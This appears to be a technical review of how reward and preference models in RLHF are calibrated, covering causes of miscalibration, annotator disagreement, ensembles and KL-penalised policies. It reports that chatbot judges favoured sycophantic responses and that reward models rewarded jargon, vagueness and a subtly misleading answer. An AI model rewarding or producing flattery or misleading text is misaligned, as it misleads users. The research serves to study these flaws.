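Preference models can be well calibrated on comparisons like those in their training data, but they tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar ones. Few studies have measured their calibration, and those studies differ too much in data, labels and formulas to establish a typical calibration error.

### Calibration on pairs

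*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study, found that preference models were well calibrated. The researchers trained models with up to 52 billion parameters on two kinds of comparison. In about 96,000 comparisons, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. In about 44,000 others, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two, which the preference model then learned to score lower.

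To check calibration, the researchers held back 35% of the data and plotted accuracy on those pairs against the score gap, beside the curve σ(gap) that a calibrated model would follow. They describe the models trained only on helpfulness as very well calibrated. Models trained on both kinds of comparison were slightly underconfident, meaning people agreed with them a little more often than the gaps implied. These results don't cover pairs on which the crowdworker marked the weakest available preference, because the data excluded them.

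Accuracy fell when the researchers looked only at pairs in which both responses scored highly. They give three reasons: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two responses that both score highly tend to have similar scores. The last reason would lower accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated model. If the typical gap in scores shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5, such a model's accuracy falls from 82% to 62%, matching the probabilities it assigns. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the models were overconfident about good responses.

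On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the preference models got 86% of the comparisons right, while people averaged 75%. But the largest model was confidently wrong on three comparisons. Each time, the better response admitted ignorance, while the worse one was thorough, well written and subtly misleading. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response apologises for not knowing, and the other explains the Electoral College but says it has 270 electors in total, when it has 538.

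Bai and colleagues suggest that the model failed because researchers had written the misleading response, whereas the training data contained only text from language models. The labels may also partly explain the failure, because they are curated verdicts that reward honesty, while the crowdworkers seldom checked facts and often preferred responses with links that didn't work. The model may therefore have correctly predicted that the crowdworkers would choose the misleading answer.

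Researchers have since reported mixed calibration results on RewardBench. Models trained on unaltered UltraFeedback labels had an ECE of 0.183 in the label-swapping experiment by Shen and colleagues. *RewardUQ* used the same training and test datasets but reports an ECE below 0.1 for models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The difference is probably partly due to selection, because the *RewardUQ* researchers ruled out training settings that gave an ECE above 0.05 when they tuned the models on UltraFeedback. These models were still slightly overconfident when they gave probabilities far from 0.5. The researchers also suspect that larger models are more overconfident, but they infer this from a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones, not from calibration error.

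*WildReward* (2026), a study of preference models trained on real users' conversations with chatbots, reports an ECE below 0.03. The researchers measured this after fitting a curve, σ(*a* × gap + *b*), to convert score gaps into probabilities. The low ECE therefore shows that accuracy rises smoothly with the gap, but not that σ of the raw gap is a good probability. Keeping only predictions with a gap of at least 0.2, about half of them, raised accuracy to 87%.

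### Calibration when there are more than two responses

Thies and colleagues measured top-1 calibration, which is how accurately a model predicts the probability that a response is the best in a set. They used a softmax to turn the model's scores for the four responses to each RewardBench 2 prompt into probabilities that each response was correct. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. A model has top-1 calibration if responses given a probability of 0.644 are correct 64.4% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

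The researchers took models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss from the benchmark's leaderboard. They sorted the probabilities of all four responses to every prompt into ten equal-width bins and plotted the errors of the ten best-calibrated models. The formula printed in the paper divides each raw score by the sum of the scores, without exponentials. That would give the last response in the example above a probability of −0.5, so the experiment presumably used the softmax.

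An ECE of this kind can't be compared with an ECE for pairs. Suppose a model gives its favourite response 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and the favourite is correct on 80% of prompts. The favourite's probability is 17 percentage points too high. But favourites make up only a quarter of the predictions, and the other probabilities are each less than six points too low, so the ECE is 0.085.

The strong but imperfect link between calibration and accuracy may partly result from how ECE is calculated. A model that always puts nearly all its probability on one response has an ECE equal to half its error rate, which is 0.10 at 80% accuracy and 0.20 at 60%. Among models that are all extremely confident, the more accurate one has the lower ECE, even if its confidence is no better at indicating when it might be wrong.

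The link was strongest for accuracy on the Focus category, which tests whether a model notices off-topic responses, and on Safety. It was weakest for mathematics and for precise instructions, such as a length limit. Thies and colleagues suggest that focus and safety are matters of degree, so confidence can rise with quality, whereas one small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong. These correlations are across models, so they don't show that any particular model is better calibrated on safety than on mathematics.

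Some uses of a preference model need the probability of a complete ranking, and good calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee that this probability is accurate. In the paper's counterexample, people produce all six rankings of three responses equally often, but the model assigns two of them a higher probability than the others.

| Ranking | How often people give it | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
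| A, B, C | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Each of the other four | 1/6 | 1/12 |

The rankings that place A above B have probabilities of 1/3, 1/12 and 1/12, which add up to 1/2. The same holds for every other pair, so the model is perfectly calibrated on pairs. Yet it gives the ranking A, B, C a probability twice its true frequency.

A Bradley–Terry model can't make this mistake. If it gives even odds on every pair, all three scores are equal, and the Plackett–Luce formula gives each ranking a probability of 1/6. The model fails in the reverse case described earlier, where people favour two opposite rankings.

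### Disagreement with the human majority

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025; later published at ICLR 2026) uses "miscalibration" in yet another sense, to mean the share of pairs on which a model's choice differs from the choice of most people. This measure does not depend on how confident the model is.

They studied five features of chatbot writing: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they took 100 queries and had GPT-4o rewrite a response to exaggerate the feature while keeping the rest the same. Rewriting can change other things by accident, so they then had GPT-4o rewrite the result back into a plain version and paired the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair. They compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models and of three chatbots acting as judges.

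Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was about 15% for list formatting and over 50% for jargon and vagueness. The chatbot judges preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half.

A calibrated model can still disagree with the majority often. If people were evenly split on every pair, a model that always predicted close to 0.5 would be calibrated and would disagree with the majority about half the time, so a disagreement rate of 39.4% doesn't mean that the models' probabilities are off by 39 points. But a preference model that disagrees with the majority on more than half of a set of pairs is overconfident on that set, whatever the scale of its scores, because it never gives its own choice a probability below 0.5.

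Two features of the test weaken this conclusion slightly. People could declare a tie but the models could not, and the formula counts any pair without a majority for the exaggerated version as a preference against it. Also, with only 100 pairs per feature, the standard error of one model's rate is about five points.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the models. They found training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing response, and trained the models to keep preferring the original winner. Average disagreement with human choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the correction, the models had favoured lists about as often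 as people did and sycophancy less often, so training them against both features moved them further from human choices.

### What causes miscalibration?

The table lists the main causes of miscalibration that act before any policy trains on the scores, and shows which way each usually pushes a model's probabilities.

| Cause | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Repeated passes over single votes | Overconfidence on new pairs |
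| Mixed data sources | Underconfidence on the cleaner source, overconfidence on the noisier one |
| Reliance on length or style | Overconfidence when the feature supports the model's choice, underconfidence when it counts against it |
| Dropped ties | Overconfidence when people have to choose |
| Choices that don't fit one score per response | Overconfidence on large gaps, underconfidence on small ones |
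| Inputs unlike the training data | Overconfidence |

#### Repeated passes over single votes

On the first pass through the data, every pair is new to the model, so its training loss is a fair test of its predictions. On later passes, it can reproduce labels it has already seen. Suppose that after three passes the model gets 95% of its training pairs right but only 75% of new ones. If it uses the same reward gap for every pair, the training loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, while the loss on new pairs is lowest at log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. Training therefore pushes the model towards assigning 95% probability to its preferred response in each new pair, even though it is right on only 75% of them.

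Several results described earlier fit this account. A second training pass drastically raised the held-out loss of Wang and colleagues' models, and the gaps of Kim and colleagues' larger DPO model rose sharply during the third pass. The Anthropic models, which were well calibrated, were typically trained for one pass. But these studies differ in many other ways, and losses and gaps don't measure how much calibration error each extra pass adds. Random label errors have the opposite effect because they pull predictions towards 0.5.

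#### Mixed data sources

Developers often combine comparisons from several collections that differ in their instructions and amount of noise. If people agree with the response the model scores higher 90% of the time in one collection and 65% of the time in another of the same size, a model that can't distinguish them learns to predict 0.775 for both. As in the earlier example of response length, the errors cancel overall, but the model is 12.5 points underconfident on the first collection and 12.5 points overconfident on the second. Pooling the votes of people with different tastes has a similar effect.

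This averaging doesn't explain why Anthropic's mixed models were slightly underconfident, because their test pairs came from the same mixture as their training pairs. The cause may be that a single pass over the training data was too short. The two kinds of data often favor opposite responses, since refusing a request is usually unhelpful but is the better response when the request is dangerous. The model has to learn to distinguish the two situations before it can be confident in either, and its score gaps may still have been growing when training ended. Bai and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

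#### Reliance on length or style

The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were all trained on the same set of comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of them and found that when only one response used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Based on that feature alone, a calibrated model would give the list a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, and the jargon a bonus of 0.18.

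In ordinary responses, though, these features accompany other qualities. An answer full of technical terms may also contain more expert detail, and the model can learn to reward the terms when people preferred the answer for its detail. The rewritten pairs separated the features from those qualities. On those pairs, people mildly disliked the five exaggerated features (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the models favoured them (+0.36).

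When two responses are otherwise equal, even a small bonus for jargon decides the comparison. With a bonus of 0.18, the model gives the jargon version a probability of only 0.54 but picks it every time. If people choose the jargon version in 30% of such pairs, the model's probability is 24 points too high. With a bonus of 2, the model makes the same choices, but its probability is 0.88 and the error is 58 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models rely too much on style, but much weaker evidence about how much this distorts their probabilities.

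#### Choices that don't follow the logistic form

The Bradley–Terry model has no output for a tie, so developers have to decide how to treat pairs that people consider equal. Suppose 40% of people prefer A, 10% prefer B and half see no difference. If developers drop the ties, A's share is 0.80 and the best-fitting reward gap is 1.39. If they count each tie as half a vote for each side, A's share is 0.65 and the best-fitting gap is 0.62. The model trained without ties correctly predicts the choices of people who have a preference. But if everyone has to choose, and those who see no difference pick at random, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

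In the model, score gaps also add up, so no set of scores could fit the three 7 to 3 votes described earlier. The best fit was underconfident about neighbouring responses and overconfident about distant ones. Careless voting can have the same effect. If one vote in ten is a random click, no response can win more than 95% of the time. But if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, adding the gaps gives a prediction that A beats C 99% of the time.

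Cyclic preferences can cause errors that don't show up in measured calibration error. If 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair. Each prediction is off by ten percentage points, but a model that always predicts 0.5 has a measured calibration error of zero, so the only visible effect is a loss of sharpness.

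Thies and colleagues used people's rankings of films and of German political parties to train a separate classifier for every pair of items, and the classifiers' probabilities were well calibrated. Converting those probabilities into Plackett–Luce weights, one per item, produced a poorly calibrated model. This doesn't prove that people's preferences were inconsistent, because separate classifiers trained on small datasets (602 people's film ratings and 170 people's party rankings) can contradict one another by chance.

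People may also base their choices on a different quantity from the one the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a simulated vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal, and people compare two routes of three moves:

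| | Points gained on the route | Moves left to the goal | Final total if the vehicle then drives straight there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | −3 | 7 | 40 |
| Detour for two coins | −1 | 11 | 38 |

The usual assumption in such tasks is that people compare the partial return, which is the number of points gained on each route. The detour gains 2 more points, so the logistic function predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. An alternative assumption is that people compare regret, which is how far each route falls short of the best possible play. The direct route has 2 points less regret, so the same function predicts that people will choose that route 88% of the time. A preference model built on the wrong assumption can therefore be badly miscalibrated in either direction.

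Which preference model fits people's choices depends partly on how researchers collect them. People followed either model closely when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained them to do so or showed them the quantity that model uses. Rewording the question also changed their choices, but the effect was significant only in some settings. The difference between the models matters less for most chatbots, because annotators usually compare single responses, for which the two models largely make the same predictions.

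#### Inputs unlike the training data

Preference models can be overconfident on pairs unlike anything in their training data, because no training label determines how large the score gap should be on those pairs. The model still produces a gap, often of its usual size, while its accuracy falls. For example, a gap of 1.39 corresponds to a predicted probability of 80% that the higher-scored response is preferred. If pairs with that gap are ranked correctly 80% of the time when familiar and 65% when unfamiliar, the model is calibrated on the familiar pairs and 15 points overconfident on the unfamiliar ones.

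In an extreme case from Anthropic's study, preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and those trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on helpfulness. A preference model gives the response it prefers a probability above 50%, so these models, which were wrong more often than right, were overconfident however small the gaps between their scores. The models trained only on helpfulness were well calibrated on helpfulness data, so good calibration on familiar comparisons is little evidence of good calibration on a different kind.

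Most changes are less drastic, and a tester needs to know whether the prompts or the responses cause the problem. Moving from UltraFeedback to RewardBench changes both. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) uses a more informative design. It changes the language of the prompts, the responses or both, and measures accuracy and ECE in each case.

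High scores can become misleading when only the source of the prompts changes. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used several small reward models to pick the best of up to 405 responses to prompts from a different dataset than the one they were trained on. A larger reward model, trained on the new dataset, then rated the winners. With one existing type of small reward model, average quality fell as the number of candidates rose, even though adding candidates can't lower the winning score. The researchers didn't measure calibration, and the larger model's ratings may differ from people's.

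## What does a preference probability mean when people disagree?

A preference probability of 0.7 can describe a divided population, in which 70% of people always choose response A and 30% always choose B. It can also describe a population in which each person chooses A 70% of the time. A model that predicts 0.7 is calibrated in both cases, but knowing who the user is could help a developer choose a response only in the first case, because in the second everyone has the same probability of choosing A.

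### Divided or undecided?

With one label per pair, a developer can't tell these two populations apart, because a randomly chosen person picks A with probability 0.7 in both. Labels from several people show how the vote on a pair splits, but not why. To find out why, the developer also has to ask some of the same people twice.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what can be learned from each kind of data. They also consider people who see no difference between the responses and pick at random because they have to choose one.

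| Population | Share choosing A | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 0.70 | 42% | 0% |
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 0.70 | 42% | 42% |
| 40% always choose A, 60% pick at random | 0.70 | 42% | 30% |

Write *p<sub>i</sub>* for person *i*'s own probability of choosing A. The difference between the last two columns measures how much this probability varies from person to person:

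$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

Asking twice still can't reveal hidden ties. If everyone saw no difference 60% of the time and preferred A otherwise, the answers would match those in the second row. Letting people declare a tie would distinguish the two cases.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated annotators. They built three kinds of population that had identical one-off votes but needed different reactions: averaging out the noise, personalising, or asking for more information. A rule that used only the one-off votes picked the right reaction about as often as chance. Only the combination of repeated answers and a tie option reliably identified all three populations. The method is harder to apply to real people because it assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first. Someone who remembers their first answer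 may repeat it, which makes wavering look like firm disagreement.

### Why the pooled gap is not the average gap

Suppose half of the population has a score gap of 4 in favour of A, and the other half has a gap of 0. The first half chooses A 98% of the time and the second half 50% of the time, so the pooled probability is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(0) = 0.74.$$

A model trained on everyone's votes learns a gap of log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, which corresponds to a probability of 0.74. The average gap is 2. The two differ because σ is nearly flat at high gaps. If the first half's gap rose from 4 to 10, the average would rise to 5, but the pooled gap would rise only to 1.10.

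A calibrated pooled probability therefore doesn't measure the average strength of preference, and the two can favour different options. If 30% of people prefer A by a gap of 4 and 70% prefer B by a gap of 1, the average gap favours A by 0.5. But the pooled probability of choosing A is 0.48, so the model scores B higher.

The average gap is an imperfect measure of how strongly people prefer one response to another, because a person's gap reflects how consistently they choose. Someone who notices every spelling mistake and always chooses the clean response over the misspelt one will have a large gap between the two, even if the mistakes hardly bother them.

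More votes of the same kind don't solve the problem. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers methods that fit a model by minimising an average loss over the data, as Bradley–Terry training does. It proves that without information about who gave each label, no such method can reliably estimate how much people's gaps vary.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled model as fitting the preferences of a "mythical user", and calculate how badly this can serve real ones. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses with probability σ(κ × difference in utility). A larger κ means more consistent choices. If each person gives one comparison, then for any training method there is some population in which the best response has at least

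$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

times the average utility that the method achieves. At a κ of 5, this is about 2.5. The figure is a worst case, so the loss in an ordinary population may be much smaller.

### Why preference models rank by Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the model's input, such as who the annotator is. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such choices ranks options by their Borda count, a score used in voting. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating an option picked at random from the set, where being matched with itself counts as half a win.

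The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give each option any score. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the order of the scores matches the order of the actual wins.

In an example from the paper, three groups of people get different utilities from three options, and everyone chooses whichever option gives them more.

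| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A has the highest average utility and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But B beats C by 90% to 10%, which gives B the highest Borda count. The best-fitting scores are 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C, so the model predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, instead of the actual 40%. If C weren't in the data, A would come first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developers compared them with.

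Real training data seldom meets the theorem's conditions. Many prompts have only two responses, in which case the Borda count follows the majority. A network's scores for one prompt also depend on what it learned from other prompts. The theorem is better read as a warning about what pooling can do than as a formula for a real model's ranking.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every option, and independently between options. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a mild condition on the shape of the variation. In the example, opinions don't vary in the same way for every option, because people disagree sharply about A and not at all about C.

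When opinions vary in other ways, no method can always rank options by their average utility from such choices. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, and in another it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, but B's average utility is 1 in the first, which is better than A, and −1 in the second, which is worse.

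Whether average utility is the right goal is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less, although the information matters a great deal to the minority who need it. Average utility would give that minority more weight, but it would also give more weight to anyone with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

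### Models that represent disagreement

In *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to build disagreement into a preference model. They used about 17,000 replies to people seeking help, each judged by two to four experts, and reduced the judgements to "acceptable" or "unacceptable". With so few experts, one unusual opinion can shift the share choosing each label a lot, so they adjusted the shares with a formula based on Bayes' rule. For each label, the formula multiplies the experts' share by the model's current prediction and divides by the model's average prediction over the dataset. It then scales the two results to sum to one.

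Suppose two of three experts accept a reply, the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.8, and its average probability for that label is 0.6. The new training target is 0.84. If the model learns to output 0.84 and its average stays the same, the next target is 0.88. The score can therefore move well away from 0.67, the share of experts who accepted the reply, so it shouldn't be read as a vote share.

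The researchers used the scores to train chatbots for emotional support. They then asked people to rate sample replies on, among other things, how many people each reply would help, using a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.78 with the Bayesian model, 2.76 with a model trained on majority votes, 2.75 with one trained on the experts' shares, and 2.69 with no preference training. These differences are too small to show that the Bayesian adjustment helped.

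Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for each response and treats the scores as normally distributed. The probability that A beats B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. Another version spreads probability over ten fixed scores. Both train on ordinary comparisons.

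Developers can use the spread of scores to avoid controversial responses. Suppose a harmful response has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, because some annotators reward its helpfulness and others penalise its harm. A safe refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The model predicts that 68% of choices will favour the harmful response. If the developer instead ranks responses by the score each would exceed 99% of the time, the refusal ranks higher, with −0.20 against −1.33 for the harmful response.

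To test this, the researchers trained models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which criterion applied. In the normal-distribution version of the method, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data alone and 77% for harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the mixture. The method thus detected that the labels followed two criteria, although its training data didn't include that information.

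They also compared harmful and safe responses to 187 prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The next table shows how often each model preferred the harmful response and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Model trained on the mixture | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
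| Normal distribution, pessimistic score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten fixed scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten fixed scores, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit came from the pessimistic ranking, since ranking by the mean did worse than the ordinary model. With 187 pairs, the improvement to 20.3% could be chance, but the improvement to 13.4% is less likely to be. The spread depends on the distribution the developer assumes, and we can't tell from anonymous comparisons whether it comes from people disagreeing with each other or from individuals wavering.

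### Ensembles that reproduce the split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent a population with several reward functions, each of which stands for one consistent point of view. (Ensembles can also express a model's own uncertainty, which is a different use.) Each function *r<sub>j</sub>* has a weight α<sub>*j*</sub> and votes for the response it scores higher. The predicted share for A is the total weight of the functions that vote for A:

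$$\hat{p}(A \succ B) = \sum_{j} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]$$

The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between this prediction and the true share of people who prefer A, averaged over pairs, is at most ε. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, because errors on different pairs can't cancel. The model in the earlier response-length example had an ECE of zero, but its squared error would be at least 0.01.

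The stricter standard is hard to meet. *Judging with Confidence* reports the same squared-error measure for its judges. The best judge, the Brier-trained Gemma model, had an expected calibration error of only 0.088, but its squared error was 0.076, a typical miss of 28 percentage points. Chance variation in the ten simulated votes per pair accounts for at most 0.025 of that squared error.

#### Why a small ensemble is enough

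The ensemble can be built like an opinion poll, by drawing *k* people at random and giving each one a reward function that reproduces their choices. On a pair where a share *p* of the population prefers A, the share in the sample has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). The squared error averaged over all possible samples is therefore at most 1/(4*k*), so at least one sample does that well. About 1/(4ε) members are enough to guarantee a squared error of at most ε, however large the population. For example, 25 members are enough for a squared error of 0.01, or a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

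The proof assumes that each person has a fixed ranking. If everyone's choices vary instead, an ensemble can still match a share of 0.7 by giving 70% of the weight to functions that always choose A, but nobody holds the views those functions represent. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that many different mixtures of people produce the same shares, so the ensemble's members needn't correspond to real groups.

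Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when the true share for every pair is known, so no known algorithm is fast in every case as the number of responses grows. Part of the difficulty is that some sets of shares are impossible. For example, if each person's preferences are consistent, it can't be true that 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. Each person can hold at most two of these preferences, so the shares can't total more than 200%, but these total 210%. With many responses, checking for all such conflicts becomes very hard. The proof concerns perfect calibration, so it doesn't rule out good approximations.

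#### Training and results

Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one model at a time. They train the first model on the vote shares and each later model on the remaining error. If 70% of annotators chose A and the first model votes for A, the ensemble predicts 1 and the remaining error is −0.3, which pushes the second model towards B. After adding each model, the researchers adjust all the ensemble weights to reduce the error. In this example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would match the vote exactly.

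Researchers trained ensembles of eight models, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on four datasets. The votes came from human annotators in three datasets and from ten reward models in the fourth. They compared each ensemble with the lowest error that a single reward function could reach by always voting with the majority. For a pair that splits 70–30, that error is 0.3², or 0.09. On all four datasets, two to four models were enough to beat this limit on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six.

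The comparison favors the ensembles because it limits a single function to choosing A or B outright. An ordinary preference model can predict 0.7 by itself by applying σ to its score gap. The results therefore don't establish that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than one well-trained preference model. An ensemble's distinctive advantage is that a developer can train a separate policy on each member, then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or sample policies in proportion to their weights.

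An accurate ensemble might also contain members with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove the most extreme members with limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is weak when people often disagree. In HelpSteer2, one of their datasets, 74% of annotators sided with the majority on average. At that level of agreement, a setting strict enough to exclude a member that always matches the minority could also remove more than half of the ensemble.

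### Whose choice should the model predict?

Predicting how a population splits makes most sense when one response has to serve many people. *Judging with Confidence* argues that a judge should distinguish a 50–50 question from an 80–20 one, and that a single verdict leaves out minority views. Predicted shares are also easy to check against new votes. But they describe the people who voted, who may differ from the people who will use the system, as in the admissions example. Even an accurate share doesn't determine what a chatbot should do. Halpern and colleagues think that on highly contested topics, a neutral answer is often better than one that mirrors public opinion.

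Predictions can be far more accurate when they are made for a specific individual, but only if people differ in stable ways. If 70% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, the best prediction for an unknown person has a Brier score of 0.21, while a prediction based on that person's past choices can reach 0. If everyone chooses A 70% of the time, using their past choices doesn't improve the score. A developer could therefore ask some people the same question twice to find out whether personalisation is worth attempting. Personalisation also requires enough data about each user, and Halpern and colleagues warn that too much personalisation can reinforce biases and create echo chambers.

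A third option is to predict what people would choose after careful thought, which would help avoid rewarding answers whose mistakes most readers miss. Some votes may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls votes non-attitudes when annotators have no real view but answer because the task requires it. The paper lists unstable answers to repeated questions as one sign of non-attitudes, and suggests excluding such responses or giving them less weight.

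But people also give unstable answers when two responses are about equally good. Removing those answers would make the remaining votes look more decisive, as dropping ties does. Someone also has to decide what counts as careful thought, including how much time, information and expertise it requires. That decision is easier for a medical question, where doctors can check the facts, than for a choice between two poems. Developers can test calibration against these careful judgements in the usual way, but the resulting probability no longer predicts what an ordinary user would choose at first sight.

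## What does reinforcement learning do with the score?

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order, because it trades each gain in reward against the KL penalty. Two preference models that rank every pair of responses the same way can therefore lead to quite different policies.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Write π(*y*) for the probability that the policy writes response *y*, π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) for the reference policy's probability, and *r*(*y*) for the reward. Training tries to maximise

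$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total, so the slope must be the same for every response:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = \text{constant}.$$

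Solving for π(*y*), as Balashankar and colleagues do in an appendix, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference policy gives every response the same probability, the result is the softmax of the rewards, with β as the temperature. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the scores don't need a natural zero here.

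If A scores 2 points more than B and β is 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by *e*², or 7.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same gap means the odds that people prefer A are 7.4 to 1. If β is 0.5, the policy multiplies the odds of writing A by 55 instead.

Training often stops far short of this optimum. In Anthropic's 2022 study of helpful and harmless assistants, Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points, and they suspected that it might be unnecessary. At the optimum for that β, a score gap of 0.01 between two responses would multiply the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by 22,000. The length of training was mainly what kept the policy from moving that far.

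They also found that, for much of training, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for the optimal policy gives the same pattern. If the reference policy's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, the optimal policy gains *s*√(2 × KL). Doubling every score would therefore double the gain at any given KL divergence without improving the responses.

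### Score, probability or log-probability

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write three responses, which score 0, 2 and 4. Against a baseline response that scores 0, their predicted chances of winning are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. With β at 1, the optimal policy depends on whether the developer uses the score or the predicted chance of winning as the reward.

| Reward | Response scoring 0 | Response scoring 2 | Response scoring 4 |
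|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Win probability | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Logarithm of win probability | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Part of the difference comes from scale. The scores span 4 points and the win probabilities span less than half a point, so the same penalty restrains the policy much more in the second row. Lowering β to 0.1 for the win probability gives shares of 0.01, 0.27 and 0.73, but the rewards still differ in shape. With the score as reward, each two-point step multiplies the odds by 7.4. With the win probability and β at 0.1, the step from 0 to 2 multiplies them by 45 and the step from 2 to 4 by only 2.8. Training then mainly suppresses the weak response and has less effect on the choice between the two good ones.

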